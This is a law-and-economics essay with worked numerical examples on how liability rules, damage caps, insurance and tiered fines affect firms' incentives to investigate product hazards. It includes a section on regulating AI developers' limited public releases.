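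This standard is less of a deterrent to searching when ignorant firms have to take expensive precautions. If the chance of a hazard were 0.3 rather than 0.1, expected harm would be 300 and a reasonable firm would make the repair without checking. A search would let it avoid an unnecessary repair seven times in ten. The firm would gain 135 from searching, the same as society. Bajtelsmit and Thistle show more generally that, for a risk-neutral firm, information has a negative private value under this standard only if informed firms spend more on care, on average, than ignorant ones.

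Bajtelsmit and Thistle also state that under this standard the private value of information is higher than its social value. That can't be right in general, since in the base example information is worth −20 to the firm and 80 to society before the cost of searching. In their formula, victims lose their compensation when a firm informs itself and takes due care, but in the example the ignorant firm wasn't paying them anything. In their summary of earlier work, they themselves report Shavell's conclusion that the incentive to search is inadequate.

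A court can instead judge a firm's precautions against the true risk, even if the firm could not have discovered that risk at a reasonable cost. In the example with the costly search and partial repair, an ignorant firm expects to pay 100. A firm that searches spends 70, plus an average of 20 on repairs. It then meets the standard, so the victims bear the remaining harm. The search saves the firm 10 but leaves society 10 worse off. The base example can't show this problem because repair there eliminates the harm.

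Kaplow and Shavell (1992), in *Private versus Socially Optimal Provision of Ex Ante Legal Advice*, study firms that pay lawyers to tell them how much liability they face. They find that these firms buy the right amount of advice under strict liability and too much under negligence. When the advice is about mistakes that courts are likely to make, firms buy too much under either rule.

The excess depends on how much a negligent firm has to pay. In the example, the ignorant firm was liable for all 1,000 of the harm, although a repair would have prevented only 800. If the court awarded only 800, the firm would expect to pay 80 without a search and 90 with one, so it would rightly choose not to search. According to Ben-Shahar, the common law does limit damages in this way, although most economic models of negligence ignore it. In his example, a stadium owner who builds a nine-foot fence where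 ten feet was appropriate is liable only for injuries from balls that a ten-foot fence would have stopped. This limit is harder to apply to a drug or a chemical, because a court often can't tell which injuries better precautions would have prevented. Still, a true-risk standard probably causes less unnecessary searching than the simple models suggest.

Courts sometimes apply a rule like this. Ben-Shahar (1997), in *Should Products Liability Be Based on Hindsight?*, notes that they often judge a product's design using information that emerged only while people were using it, with asbestos as a prominent example. Goeschl and Pfrommer report his finding that such a rule leads firms to take either too much or too little care. Judging the design by the state of the art at the time mostly has the same effect, but it does give firms the right incentive to invest in safety devices before a product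 goes on sale.

### Hazards that call for withdrawal

Some hazards can't be fixed, and the right response to finding one is to stop selling the product. Negligence law handles these hazards badly. Shavell explains that it mostly concerns how carefully people do something, and seldom whether or how much they do it, possibly because courts would struggle to determine the right amount.

Suppose a product earns 300 and with probability 0.1 has a hazard that will cause harm of 1,000 whatever precautions the firm takes. Searching for the hazard costs 5. Under strict liability, a firm that finds the hazard withdraws the product, giving up 300 to avoid paying 1,000. The expected gain from searching is 0.1 × 700, or 70, before the cost of the search. Under a negligence rule that considers only precautions and not the decision to sell, the firm owes nothing and keeps selling the product even if it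 finds the hazard, so it has no reason to spend 5 on a search. If firms are likely to need to pause or withdraw products after finding hazards, this is a strong reason to prefer strict liability, or at least to make withdrawal part of the standard of care.

Goeschl and Pfrommer make a case for a negligence rule when hazards are discovered only through use. They cite an estimate that more than half of approved drugs have serious adverse effects that pre-approval trials didn't detect. In their model, many potential users decide whether to adopt a new technology, such as a genetically modified crop that might spread to neighbouring farms. If enough of them adopt it, everyone learns whether it is harmful.

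Under strict liability, each user pays for the harm expected from their own use, but everyone shares the knowledge it produces, so too few people may try the technology. Under negligence, users who take the required care don't pay for the remaining harm, so more of them are willing to experiment. The court can also set the required level of care so that only those with the most to gain will try the technology.

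Goeschl and Pfrommer find that negligence does better than strict liability only when the stakes are large and the technology is worth using only for what others will learn from it. If some use is worthwhile apart from that learning, strict liability is enough. Negligence also leaves victims to bear the harm from the experiment. The argument for negligence is weaker for a single manufacturer, which keeps more of the benefit of what it learns and can often test before it sells.

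### Insurance

Shavell assumed that firms don't mind risk and can't insure against it, but many injurers rarely pay for harm directly. Research cited by Bajtelsmit and Thistle found only thirteen cases in twenty-five years in which outside company directors had to pay damages with their own money. Insurers can still encourage firms to be careful by charging less to those that take precautions. But a firm that discovers its product is dangerous may then face a higher premium.

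In a simple example, a firm has wealth of 100 and dislikes risk, so its satisfaction rises with the square root of its wealth. Its product is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and the firm can find out which for free. A safe product does no harm, while a dangerous one leads to claims of 68 on average, or 40 if the firm spends 24 on care. The firm is strictly liable, and insurers charge a premium equal to the claims they expect.

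If the firm stays ignorant, it pays a premium of 34 and keeps 66. It takes no care, because spending 24 would lower its premium by only 14. If it tests, half the time it learns that the product is safe and keeps all 100. Otherwise it spends 24 on care and 40 on insurance, and keeps 36. Testing lowers its average cost from 34 to 32, but makes the cost uncertain. The average of the square roots of 100 and 36 is 8, which is the square root of 64, so the firm values this gamble the same as keeping 64 for certain. It therefore prefers to stay ignorant and keep 66.

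Bajtelsmit and Thistle call this gamble "classification risk". In their model, information is worth having under strict liability only if it saves more in care and accident costs than the firm would pay to avoid the gamble. Here it saves 2 and the firm would pay 4 to avoid the gamble, so the information is worth −2 to the firm. Its social value is also −2, because victims receive full compensation and the insurer breaks even whether or not the firm tests. The firm's refusal to test is therefore efficient.

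This conclusion depends on money fully making up for the injury. The test would have reduced expected harm from 34 to 20, which matters a great deal if the harm is death or permanent disability. The conclusion also depends on how much the firm dislikes risk. A large company whose shareholders own many other investments should behave more like the firm in Shavell's model than a small manufacturer or a doctor would.

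Dislike of risk makes ignorance attractive only when insurance is available. Bajtelsmit and Thistle find that without insurance, even someone who dislikes risk always benefits from free information under strict liability, because staying ignorant offers no protection from a large loss.

A better insurance contract also solves the problem. The insurer could charge the firm 32 whatever the test result, and refund 24 if the firm finds a danger and spends that amount on care. The firm would then keep 68 for certain, which is better than staying ignorant, and the insurer would still break even. The firm has to sign before the test, because a firm that knew its product was safe would refuse to pay. Bajtelsmit and Thistle also describe their earlier work on a uniform negligence standard, in which information always has a positive private value if insurers can't tell whether a firm has informed itself.

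Negligence gives insured firms a stronger reason to search than strict liability does. If a firm in the example were liable whenever it failed to test, but owed nothing after testing and taking due care, the most it could have to pay after a test would be 24, the cost of care. The firm would value the test at about 21.6, but 20 of that is no benefit to society because it comes from leaving victims to bear the remaining harm.

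### What the argument assumes

The case for strict liability assumes that victims can trace their injuries to the firm. If they sometimes can't, the firm expects to pay some smaller amount L for an unrepaired hazard, and it searches only if

L > C + k/p.

In the base example this comes to 250, so the firm would search even if it paid for only a quarter of the harm. If L were between 200 and 250, a firm that already knew about the hazard would repair it, but no firm would search for it.

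In the base example, the firm would search even if it expected to pay for much less than the full harm, because the repair is cheap by comparison. If the repair cost 800, a search would still leave society 15 better off, but the firm would search only if it expected to pay more than 850 of the 1,000 in harm. Strict liability is therefore least reliable at making firms search when the repair is expensive, which is also when a firm has the most to lose from finding a hazard.

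The argument also assumes that searching doesn't make a firm more likely to have to pay, but test reports can give victims the evidence they need to win in court. The firm must also have enough assets. A firm with assets of 240 can't lose more than that, however much harm it causes, so it would choose not to search even in the base example.

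## How limits on what a firm can pay weaken its search

Economists call a firm judgment-proof if its assets are less than the harm it might cause. Such a firm pays for only part of the harm, so it may gain less from finding a hazard than society does. A legal cap on damages has much the same effect on a firm that could afford to pay more. People who would leave safety to liability and people who favour regulation disagree partly about how often firms escape paying for the full harm.

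### Three ranges of liability

In the base example, a search costs 5 and has a one-in-ten chance of finding a hazard that costs 200 to repair. Suppose a clean result is worth nothing to the firm (B = 0). Society gains 75 if the firm searches and repairs what it finds. The firm's choice depends on L, the amount it expects to pay for an unrepaired hazard.

| Expected payment (L) | Would it repair a known hazard? | Net gain from searching, no duty | Net gain from searching, duty to act |
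|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Only if obliged | −5 | −15 |
| 220 | Yes | −3 | −3 |
| 240 | Yes | −1 | −1 |
| 400 | Yes | +15 | +15 |

If L is below C (200 here), a duty to act makes searching even less attractive. If L is between C and C + k/p (200 to 250), the firm would repair a hazard it knew about but doesn't search for one. If L is above 250, the firm searches and repairs what it finds, with or without a duty to act.

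A small subsidy can produce a large social gain in the middle range. When L is 220, paying the firm slightly more than 3 to search produces a gain of 75. When L is 100, a payment of 5 would cover the cost of the search but wouldn't lead to a repair. The government would have to impose a duty to act, pay the firm 15, and check that it searched. If L is low because the firm has few assets, the firm may be unable to afford the repair, and a duty can then only stop it from selling the product.

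The middle range is k/p wide, so it is wider for rarer hazards. If the chance of a hazard were 1 in 100, a search would still leave society 3 better off, but the firm would search only if it expected to pay more than 700. A firm that expected to pay 600 would not search, even though it would spend 200 to repair a hazard it knew about.

These boundaries are less sharp if the firm can choose how thoroughly to search. Suppose, as before, that an investigation with probability s of reaching a definite answer costs 5s². A firm that expects to pay 240 chooses s = 0.4 and finds four hazards in ten. It searches fully only if L is at least 300, although a full search would be best for society at any level of L.

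The gap between the private and social value of searching is largest for catastrophes. If the hazard would cause harm of 100,000 rather than 1,000, society's gain from the search rises from 75 to 9,975, but a firm with assets of 240 still loses 1 by searching.

### Caps and escaped lawsuits

A firm may also pay less than the full harm because nobody takes it to court. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, call this the "disappearing defendant" problem and criticise earlier work for treating it as equivalent to the judgment-proof problem.

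The difference between a firm that is rarely sued and one that can't pay full damages matters for hazards that can only be partly fixed. Suppose a partial repair costs 50 and reduces the harm from 1,000 to 400. A firm that faces a lawsuit one time in four expects to pay 250 in damages without the repair and 100 with it, so it makes the repair. A firm that always faces a lawsuit but has assets of only 250 loses all 250 with or without the repair. It has no reason to make the repair, or to pay for a search that could at best lead to one. It would also lose the same 250 whether a hazard caused harm of 500 or 50,000, so it won't pay to find out which.

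Courts can make up for victims who don't sue by multiplying the damages awarded to those who do. If victims sue one time in four, quadruple damages restore the full incentive to search, provided the firm can pay them. Raising damages has no effect on a firm that would already lose all its assets.

Lawmakers can require firms to hold enough assets or buy liability insurance before they start a risky activity. Firms with few assets have little reason to buy insurance voluntarily, since part of the premium would cover losses they would never have had to pay. According to *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005), both requirements can lead firms to make better decisions, but they may also keep out firms with few assets whose activities are worthwhile. Compulsory insurance tends to improve care if insurers can observe it and to weaken care if they can't.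 It probably weakens search more often than it weakens physical precautions, since insurers would find search effort as hard to judge as courts do.

### When evidence arrives gradually

In the models so far, a search either gives a definite answer or fails. Real investigations often produce evidence gradually, and the firm has to decide when to stop. *Liability Design with Information Acquisition* (Poggi and Strulovici, 2020) studies this decision for a firm whose liability is capped. One of its motivating cases is a California court's decision to hold lead paint manufacturers responsible for dangers that they knew or should have known about decades earlier.

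In their model, a product is either dangerous (y = 1) or safe (y = 0), and the firm starts with its own estimate of the chance that it is dangerous. It then watches a running total of evidence,

X = (2y − 1)t + σW,

where t is the time spent investigating, W is random noise (a Brownian motion) and σ is the amount of noise. The total tends to rise by 1 per unit of time if the product is dangerous and fall by 1 if it is safe. Investigating costs c per unit of time. At some point the firm stops and either launches the product (d = 1) or abandons it (d = 0).

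A dangerous product causes harm H if the firm launches it. The regulator can impose a penalty ψ only if harm occurs, and the penalty can't exceed the cap L. The firm's payoff is

d(π − yψ) − ct,

where π is its profit from a launch. Society's payoff is

d(β − yH) − ct,

where β is the social benefit of a launch before counting any harm. Poggi and Strulovici assume that

L/π < H/β.

The harm from a launch is larger relative to the benefit for society than for the firm, though the benefit to society may still exceed the firm's profit.

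The firm does best by choosing two thresholds. It launches when the evidence of safety is strong enough, abandons the product when the evidence of danger is strong enough, and otherwise keeps investigating. Poggi and Strulovici prove that even if the regulator always imposes the maximum penalty L, the firm launches on weaker evidence than would be best for society.

The proof compares what a launch is worth to each side. If the current chance of danger is q, a launch is worth u = π − qL to the firm and v = β − qH to society. These are related by

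v = (H/L)(u − m), where m = π − βL/H.

Two steps turn the firm's problem into society's. The first subtracts m from the value of a launch. The assumption about costs and benefits guarantees that m is positive, so launching becomes less attractive while abandoning is still worth nothing, and the firm would want stronger evidence of safety before launching. The second step multiplies the value of a launch by H/L, which is more than 1. This has the same effect on the firm's choices as making investigation cheaper, so the firm would again want stronger evidence.

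The shortfall can be large. Suppose a launch is worth 100 to both the firm and society, a dangerous product does harm of 1,000, and the firm can pay at most 250. The product has a 10% chance of being dangerous, investigating costs 20 a year, and σ = 1. With the maximum penalty, the firm launches once the chance of danger falls to 8.3%. It would be best for society if the firm kept investigating until the chance was 1.2%, or 1.3% if a launch were worth 150 to society.

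After bad early results, the firm may also investigate for too long, looking for reassurance when stopping would be better for society. In this example, it abandons the product only when the chance of danger reaches 86%, whereas the best threshold for society is 81%.

### Penalties that fall with the evidence

The regulator can charge a careful firm less, even though it can't threaten a careless one with more than the cap. Suppose it waives the penalty of 250 if the firm's evidence was at least 4.5 times as likely to come from a safe product as from a dangerous one, but still imposes it on a firm that launched with weaker evidence. For a product that started with a 10% chance of being dangerous, evidence 4.5 times as likely to come from a safe product lowers that chance to about 2.4%.

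| | Chance of danger at launch | Dangerous products stopped | Average time investigating | Social gain per product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty always 250 | 8.3% | 18% | 6 weeks | 14 |
| Penalty waived for strong evidence | 2.4% | 78% | 9 months | 53 |
| Best for society | 1.2% | 90% | 13 months | 57 |

A firm facing the flat penalty of 250 gains little from another month of testing, because it would owe the same 250 if the product turned out to be dangerous. With the waiver, the extra testing also removes the penalty. The firm's expected profit is about 75 under both rules, so nearly all the benefit goes to the public. But a firm that had earned the waiver would pay victims nothing, so someone else would have to compensate them.

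The waiver doesn't achieve the best outcome for society, which requires the firm to wait until the chance of danger is 1.2%. To make the firm wait that long, the regulator would have to pay it about 780 if the product then caused harm. Poggi and Strulovici allow such negative penalties as a reward for unusually careful investigation, but a legislature seems unlikely to vote for one. Little would be lost without the payment here, because the waiver already provides more than nine-tenths of the possible gain.

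In this model, firms that think their products are more dangerous investigate more. Under the flat penalty, firms that start with a 10% or 20% estimate of danger both launch once that estimate falls to 8.3%. The firm that starts at 20% needs evidence that is 2.7 times as likely to come from a safe product as from a dangerous one, compared with 1.2 times for the firm that starts at 10%. A firm that starts at 5% launches immediately because its estimate is already below 8.3%.

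Poggi and Strulovici prove that, under any sensible penalty schedule, firms that are more pessimistic about their product's safety demand at least as much evidence before launching as more optimistic firms do. A firm that knew its product was safe would launch at once, so further investigation can be worthwhile only if the product might be dangerous. The more likely the firm thinks danger is, the more it stands to gain by continuing to investigate.

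This ordering depends on the penalty applying only after harm. Suppose the regulator instead charged every firm a fee at launch, with lower fees for firms with stronger evidence. A firm with a safe product can expect good evidence to arrive quickly, so it may be willing to wait for the lower fee. A firm with a dangerous product expects to wait longer with less chance of success, so it may launch on weaker evidence.

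When firms have different private estimates of how dangerous their products are, a regulator can lower the penalty in steps. It sets the first reduction so that the most optimistic firms will gather just enough evidence to earn it. It sets the next one for slightly more pessimistic firms, which must gather more evidence, and so on. This can achieve any set of launch thresholds at least as strict as those under the flat penalty, as long as more pessimistic firms face stricter thresholds. The regulator doesn't have to ask firms for their estimates in advance, which is useful because many would have a reason to lie.

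But the regulator does need to see the evidence once harm has occurred. The model assumes that a firm can't run several tests and keep only the good results, though a company that expects its files to be inspected might do exactly that. Kuvalekar, Ramos and Schneider (2023), in *The wrong kind of information*, examine a related problem, in which a court can verify only part of what people knew when they took a risk. Some people would go ahead with any project, and the court uses the verifiable part to judge whether a defendant is one of them. The threat of punishment can then deter well-meaning people from acting on good information that they can't prove they had. Improving the verifiable information can even make decisions worse overall. So a regulator that rewards documented tests may lead firms to neglect other sources of knowledge, such as the judgement of experienced engineers.

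### When a firm with little to lose tests too much

Requate, Friehe and Sengupta (2023) study the general case of judgment-proof firms in *Liability and the incentive to improve information about risk*. Friehe and Schulte study a firm that also needs a regulator's approval to sell its product, and find that limited liability can make the firm search too little or too much.

Suppose a product is worth 60 to both the firm and society but has a 10% chance of causing harm of 1,000. Expected harm is 100, so a regulator would refuse to approve it. The firm can run a test for 20 that detects half of all dangerous products and never fails a safe one. If the product passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 5%, expected harm falls to 53, and the regulator approves it.

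Society gains only 7 on average from the test, before its cost of 20, because half the dangerous products still reach the market. But a firm that can pay at most 200 expects to gain 47, so it runs the test and leaves society 13 worse off. A firm that had to pay for all the harm would not run it. The firm with limited liability values approval too highly because other people bear most of the remaining risk.

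### Testing AI systems on the public

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) apply similar ideas to an AI developer that can learn about harm by releasing its system to some of the public. They call this beta testing, and cite Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 as an example. Even a limited release may harm people who don't use the system, for instance by helping fraudsters or spreading false information.

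There are two periods and N households. In the first period, the developer chooses how many households may use the system. In the second, it can release the system to everyone or withdraw it. Let v be what the system is worth to each user, which is also the price the developer charges. Let e be the expected harm that one user's activity does to each household, and let χ be the developer's own exposure to that harm, measured so that χ = 1 means the developer suffers as much as one household. With no regulation, the developer releases the system to everyone immediately if

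χe ≤ v.

A planner who cared about everyone's welfare would do so only if

(N + χ)e ≤ v.

The developer may also have a lower estimate of e than the planner. For both reasons, it sometimes skips a test that the planner would require. A developer that suffers none of the harm (χ = 0) and faces no liability has no reason to test.

When the developer does test, it does so on more people than the planner would. Suppose a test on n households produces useful information with probability (n/M)^α, where M is the number needed for certainty and α is between 0 and 1. Let Λ be the expected future gain per household from the information, divided by the loss from letting one more household use the system now. Then the best size for the test is

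n = M(αΛN/M)^(1/(1−α)),

up to a maximum of M. Both planner and developer use this formula, but the developer ignores most of the current harm and may be too hopeful about the future, so its Λ is higher.

For example, suppose the system is worth 10 to each user in each period. The planner thinks it equally likely that each user does no harm to others or does harm of 40 in total. On average, each first-period user does harm of 20 and gains 10, a net loss to society of 10. Learning the truth would be worth 5 per household in the second period, because there is a 50% chance that the system is harmless and worth 10. So Λ is 5/10, or 0.5. If α is ½ and the planner can be sure of learning the truth only by releasing the system to everyone, the planner tests on one household in sixteen and has a 25% chance of learning it.

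The table compares this with what a developer would do if it suffered none of the harm itself.

| Rule | Developer's estimate of the chance of harm | Households using the system in the first period |
|---|---|---|
| Planner's choice | – | 6.25% |
| Liability for all harm | 50% | 6.25% |
| Liability for all harm | 40% | 25% |
| Liability for all harm | 20% | 100% |
| Liability up to the period's revenue | 50% | 100% |

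Making the developer pay for all the harm works perfectly if the developer shares the planner's beliefs. A slightly more optimistic developer expects to pay less, so it tests on too many people, and a very optimistic one doesn't think a test is necessary.

Limited liability causes the same failure even when the developer is not optimistic. If the system is equally likely to be safe or to do harm of 40 per user, but the developer can lose only the 10 it charged, the developer breaks even when the system is harmful and earns 10 when it is safe. It expects a profit of 5 per user, so it releases the system to everyone. Society loses 10 per household in the first period to obtain information worth 5.

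Guerreiro and colleagues also consider taxing expected harm in advance. The correct tax depends on what the developer believes, and developers would pretend to be pessimistic to pay less. If the tax can't exceed revenue, developers make good decisions in the second period but run tests that are too large in the first. In the example, the tax would take all the revenue from the test, so the developer would lose nothing by adding more users and would be more likely to get useful information.

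One proposed solution is for the regulator to limit the size of the test and then use the results to decide whether to allow a full release. In the example, the regulator would let 6.25% of households use the system in the first period. Whatever developers believe, they want to test on at least that many households, so they all choose the maximum and the regulator doesn't need to know their beliefs. The rule also works when developers have limited liability.

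The rule must both require a test and let the regulator act on the results. If the regulator could only approve or refuse the system at the start, it would refuse, and nobody would discover whether the system was safe. If it required a test but couldn't act on the results, a developer with no liability would release the system even after learning that it was harmful.

In an earlier version of the paper, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) concluded that neither approval nor mandatory testing was enough. They recommended combining mandatory testing with liability, which came close to the best outcome when tests were cheap, even for developers with limited liability. In the 2026 version, liability is no longer necessary because the regulator controls both the size of the test and the later release.

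The newer proposal is demanding for the regulator, which has to estimate the benefits, the possible harm and how much a test of a given size would reveal. It also relies on being able to withdraw a system after release. If that isn't possible, the model's best policy is simply to allow systems whose expected benefits exceed their expected harm and forbid the rest.

A more serious limitation is that the developer in this model never decides how hard to look. Information comes automatically from use, everyone sees it, and the only downside of the test is the harm it causes. The regulator only has to restrain developers that want to release too widely. If the evidence has to come from laboratory research, the developer can save money by doing less research, and limiting the number of users won't make it do more.

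A regulator can still encourage such research by refusing to approve a product until the firm has investigated it. Suppose the product in the base example would earn 300 and the firm couldn't sell it without a search. Nine times in ten the search would find nothing and the firm would earn 300. Otherwise it would pay 200 for the repair and earn 100. After paying for the search it would expect to make 275, so it would search even if it had no liability. But a token search might satisfy the regulator, and the firm would have much less reason to keep looking once it had approval.

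## The case for penalties that depend on whether the firm investigated

Most of the liability models so far assume that looking for a hazard doesn't make a firm easier to catch. But an investigation leaves behind test results, memos and employees who know what the firm found, and regulators can subpoena all of them. A firm may therefore prefer not to look, even if it has plenty of assets and the law makes it pay for the harm it does.

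Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000) argue in *Environmental Self-Auditing* that the fine for a hazard should depend on whether the firm investigated. They give the example of the Coors Brewing Company, which discovered during a costly environmental review of its brewery in Golden, Colorado, that spilled beer was causing harmful and illegal emissions of ethanol. Coors disclosed the results, and the state then sought more than $1 million in fines, although it would never have known about the emissions without the company's review.

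### Why a single fine discourages search

In their model, a firm doesn't know how much harm h its operations will do, or how to prevent it. It can find out both by spending k. It can then pay a remedy cost C, which eliminates the harm, or leave the hazard alone. Society is better off with the repair if C is less than h, so an investigation is worthwhile if

k < E[h − C; C < h].

Here E[…; C < h] is an average over everything the firm might find, counting zero whenever the condition after the semicolon fails.

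Let r₁ be the chance that the regulator catches a firm that investigated and left the hazard in place, and r₀ the lower chance that it catches a firm that never looked. Suppose it charges the same fine F in both cases. To make informed firms repair the right hazards, it has to set the fine so that r₁F = h. A firm that knows about a hazard then expects to pay h for leaving it, and repairs it if C is less than h. But a firm that has not looked expects to pay only r₀F, so it investigates only if

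k < E[r₀F − C; C < h] − E[(r₁ − r₀)F; C ≥ h].

This differs from society's rule in two ways. For hazards worth repairing, society gains h − C from the investigation, but the firm gains only r₀F − C, because not investigating would have cost it r₀F, which is less than h. For hazards too expensive to repair, society gains nothing and the firm loses, because investigating makes it more likely to be fined. According to Pfaff and Sanchirico, public debate had focused entirely on this second problem.

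In one of their examples, the regulator catches 30% of firms that investigated and 15% of those that didn't. If the fine is h/0.3, where h is the harm, a firm that investigated expects to pay the full h, but a firm that didn't expects to pay only half of it.

Adding a second hazard to the worked example shows both problems. There is still a 10% chance of a hazard that would do harm of 1,000 and costs 200 to repair, and a search still costs 5. There is also a 10% chance of a second hazard, which would do the same harm but costs 1,500 to repair. The fine is 3,333.

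| | Expected cost without a search | Expected cost with a search | Net gain from searching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society | 200 | 125 | +75 |
| Firm, strict liability | 100 | 125 | −25 |
| Firm, negligence | 50 | 25 | +25 |

Under strict liability, the firm would not search even if searching were free. It gains 100 less from searching than society does, and each hazard accounts for half of the difference.

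A negligence rule that fines the firm only for hazards it should have repaired removes the problem with the second hazard, because the firm owes nothing for leaving it alone, but the firm still undervalues finding the first one. A firm that doesn't know about that hazard expects to pay only 500 if it is present, not 1,000, so the firm's gain from searching is 50 less than society's. The firm still searches in this example because searching is cheap. If a search cost 40, the firm would lose 10 by searching, even though society would gain 40.

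### A higher fine for firms that did not look

Pfaff and Sanchirico's main remedy is to fine firms h/r₁ if they investigated and h/r₀ if they didn't. In the example, these fines are 3,333 and 6,667. A firm with an unrepaired hazard then expects to pay 1,000 whether or not it investigated, so investigating no longer raises its expected fine. The firm gains 75 from investigating, which is also society's gain.

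The firm pays the lower fine even if it leaves the hazard in place and tells nobody. The US Environmental Protection Agency's audit policy is stricter, since it requires firms to disclose and correct their violations before it reduces their penalties, but this condition can be wasteful. Suppose the regulator charged nothing to firms that reported and repaired a hazard, and 6,667 to everyone else. A firm that found the second hazard could repair it for 1,500 or leave it and expect to pay 2,000. It would choose the repair, which costs 500 more than the harm it prevents. Searching would then be worth only 25, both to the firm and to society.

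The condition does no harm if every hazard is worth repairing. Friesen (2000), in *Creating Incentives for Industry Self-Policing*, studies that case and finds that the audit policy's structure of fines can lead firms to audit themselves. In her model, the extra risk of detection after an audit makes no difference, because firms that audit also correct and report what they find, so they have nothing left to hide.

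To charge two different fines, a regulator has to know which firms investigated. In an earlier version of their paper, Pfaff and Sanchirico (1997) argued that a regulator that uses a firm's investigation to catch it must know that the firm investigated. This is persuasive when an inspector finds the firm's report, but less so when the inspector catches the firm in some other way, because the firm may never have investigated or may have hidden the results. In the 2000 version, they concede that regulators probably can't observe a firm's effort, and they propose three substitutes.

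### What a regulator can observe instead

The first substitute is how the regulator detected the hazard. Among the firms it catches, suppose 70% of those that investigated have a revealing document in their files, compared with 20% of those that didn't. (An ignorant firm might still have an engineer's worried email.) A firm that investigated then has a 21% chance of detection with a document and a 9% chance of detection without one. For an ignorant firm, the chances are 3% and 12%. Let D be the fine when there is a document and N the fine when there isn't. Both kinds of firm expect to pay for exactly the harm they do if

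0.21D + 0.09N = h

0.03D + 0.12N = h.

The solution is D = 4h/3 and N = 8h. Pfaff and Sanchirico give D as one-third of the harm, h, but this must be an error, because firms that investigate would then expect to pay 0.79h and firms that don't would expect to pay 0.97h.

They show that a solution exists whenever an investigation changes the share of detections that involve documents. But if the change is small, the solution may be absurd. If documents turned up in 50% of cases against firms that investigated and 40% of cases against firms that didn't, the regulator would have to fine firms without documents 20 times the harm and pay firms with documents more than 13 times the harm.

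The second substitute is disclosure, which works because only a firm that has investigated has anything to report. The regulator charges h for a hazard that a firm reports and h/r₀ for one that the regulator finds itself. In the example, a firm that discovers a hazard can report it and pay 1,000, or keep quiet and face a 30% chance of paying 6,667, which is 2,000 on average. It therefore reports any hazard it doesn't repair. A firm that never investigated also expects to pay 1,000 for a hazard, so investigating doesn't raise its expected penalty.

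Offering lower fines to those who confess is an older idea. Kaplow and Shavell (1991), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, consider people who already know whether they have done something harmful. If offenders face a 15% chance of a fine of 1,000, the government can let them confess and pay 150. They are as likely as before to offend, but the government no longer has to inspect those who confess. People who dislike risk also benefit, because they pay a known amount instead of risking the larger fine. And the government can threaten prison for those who don't confess without imprisoning anyone, because all the offenders confess.

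Kaplow and Shavell's discount is too small for a firm that has to investigate before it has anything to confess. They set the fine for confessing equal to what the offender would expect to pay by staying silent. In the example, this is 2,000 because the firm is easier to catch once it has investigated. A firm that never investigated would expect to pay only 1,000, so it still has a reason not to investigate. Pfaff and Sanchirico's fine for confessing is half as large, at 1,000, because it has to reward the firm for investigating as well as for confessing.

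The third substitute is an extra fine for any hazard that the firm would have repaired if it had known about it. In the example, the regulator charges 3,333 for the hazard that costs 1,500 to repair and 10,000 for the one that costs 200. Only a firm that doesn't investigate risks paying the 10,000, because a firm that investigates repairs that hazard. The extra 6,667 is just large enough to offset both of the firm's reasons for not investigating.

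Pfaff and Sanchirico call this rule "inverse negligence". It punishes a firm for not knowing about a hazard that it could have repaired cheaply. They point out that criminal law usually does the opposite, punishing a firm more severely if it knew about a hazard and did nothing. The regulator can apply the rule without knowing what the firm did, but it needs to know roughly what different hazards cost to repair.

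| What the fine depends on | Lower fine | Higher fine |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the firm investigated | 3,333 | 6,667 |
| Whether there was a revealing document | 1,333 | 8,000 |
| Whether the firm disclosed the hazard | 1,000 | 6,667 |
| Whether the hazard was worth repairing | 3,333 | 10,000 |

All of these rules give the firm the right incentive to search, but the higher fines are 6.7 to 10 times the harm. Pfaff and Sanchirico assume that firms can pay whatever the rule requires, but in practice many could not. *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) cites a finding that 36% of organisations convicted of US federal crimes between 1984 and 1990 couldn't afford to compensate for even the harm.

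If no firm could pay more than 3,333, the regulator could still prevent investigation from raising a firm's expected penalty by halving the penalty for firms that had investigated. Every firm with an unrepaired hazard would then expect to pay 500. The firm in the example would search and make the cheaper repair, but no firm would make repairs that cost between 500 and 1,000.

The regulator also has to know how much an investigation raises the chance of detection. Pfaff and Sanchirico suggest asking the firms, which already complain about this. They reason that a single firm's answer would do little to change the fines it later faced. This is plausible for an industry with thousands of similar plants, but less so for one with a handful of large firms, which would all gain by exaggerating the increase. And if a hazard is so new that nobody has yet paid a fine for it, the regulator has no figures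 to collect.

### Firms that investigate their own employees

Arlen and Kraakman apply similar ideas to misconduct by a firm's employees, such as securities fraud or illegal dumping. They build on a 1994 article in which Arlen showed that strict liability can discourage firms from looking for crimes by their staff. Monitoring reduces a firm's liability by deterring some employees, but adds to it by helping the authorities discover the crimes that still occur.

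Suppose five employees break the law if the firm doesn't monitor them, and the authorities detect each offence with probability 1/5. If the firm does monitor them, only three break the law, but the probability of detection rises to 1/2. With a fine of F per detected offence, the firm expects to pay F without monitoring and 1.5F with it, plus the cost of monitoring. The firm therefore won't monitor at any level of fine, and a larger fine gives it more reason not to.

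The firm may monitor too little even if monitoring lowers its liability. Suppose instead that monitoring cuts the number of offences from five to two and raises the chance of detection from 1/5 to 1/3. Each offence does harm h, and the fine is 3h, so a firm that monitors expects to pay h per offence. Monitoring prevents harm of 3h but reduces the firm's expected fines by only h, from 3h to 2h. Tripling the fine to 9h would give the firm the right incentive to monitor. But it would then expect to pay 3h for each offence that still occurs, so it would spend too much on other kinds of prevention and produce too little.

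Arlen and Kraakman recommend a high default fine, with a much lower one for firms that monitor their staff, investigate suspicions and report what they find. In the first example, the fines could be 5h and 2h. Monitoring would then reduce the firm's expected fines from 5h to 3h, a saving of 2h. Society would also gain 2h, because monitoring prevents two offences.

The lower fine is above zero because the firm should still pay for the harm that remains. If there were no fine, the firm would have no reason to give up an activity that was too harmful to continue, as under a negligence rule.

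Employees often can't tell whether they are being monitored. Suppose they believe they are, so only three of them break the law. If the firm secretly skips the monitoring, each offence has a 1/5 chance of being detected and bringing the default fine of 5h. The firm's expected fines are then 3h, the same as if it had monitored, and it saves the cost of monitoring. Employees can work this out, so the firm's warnings don't deter them. If monitoring costs h, the default fine has to be more than about 6.7h to make the warnings believable.

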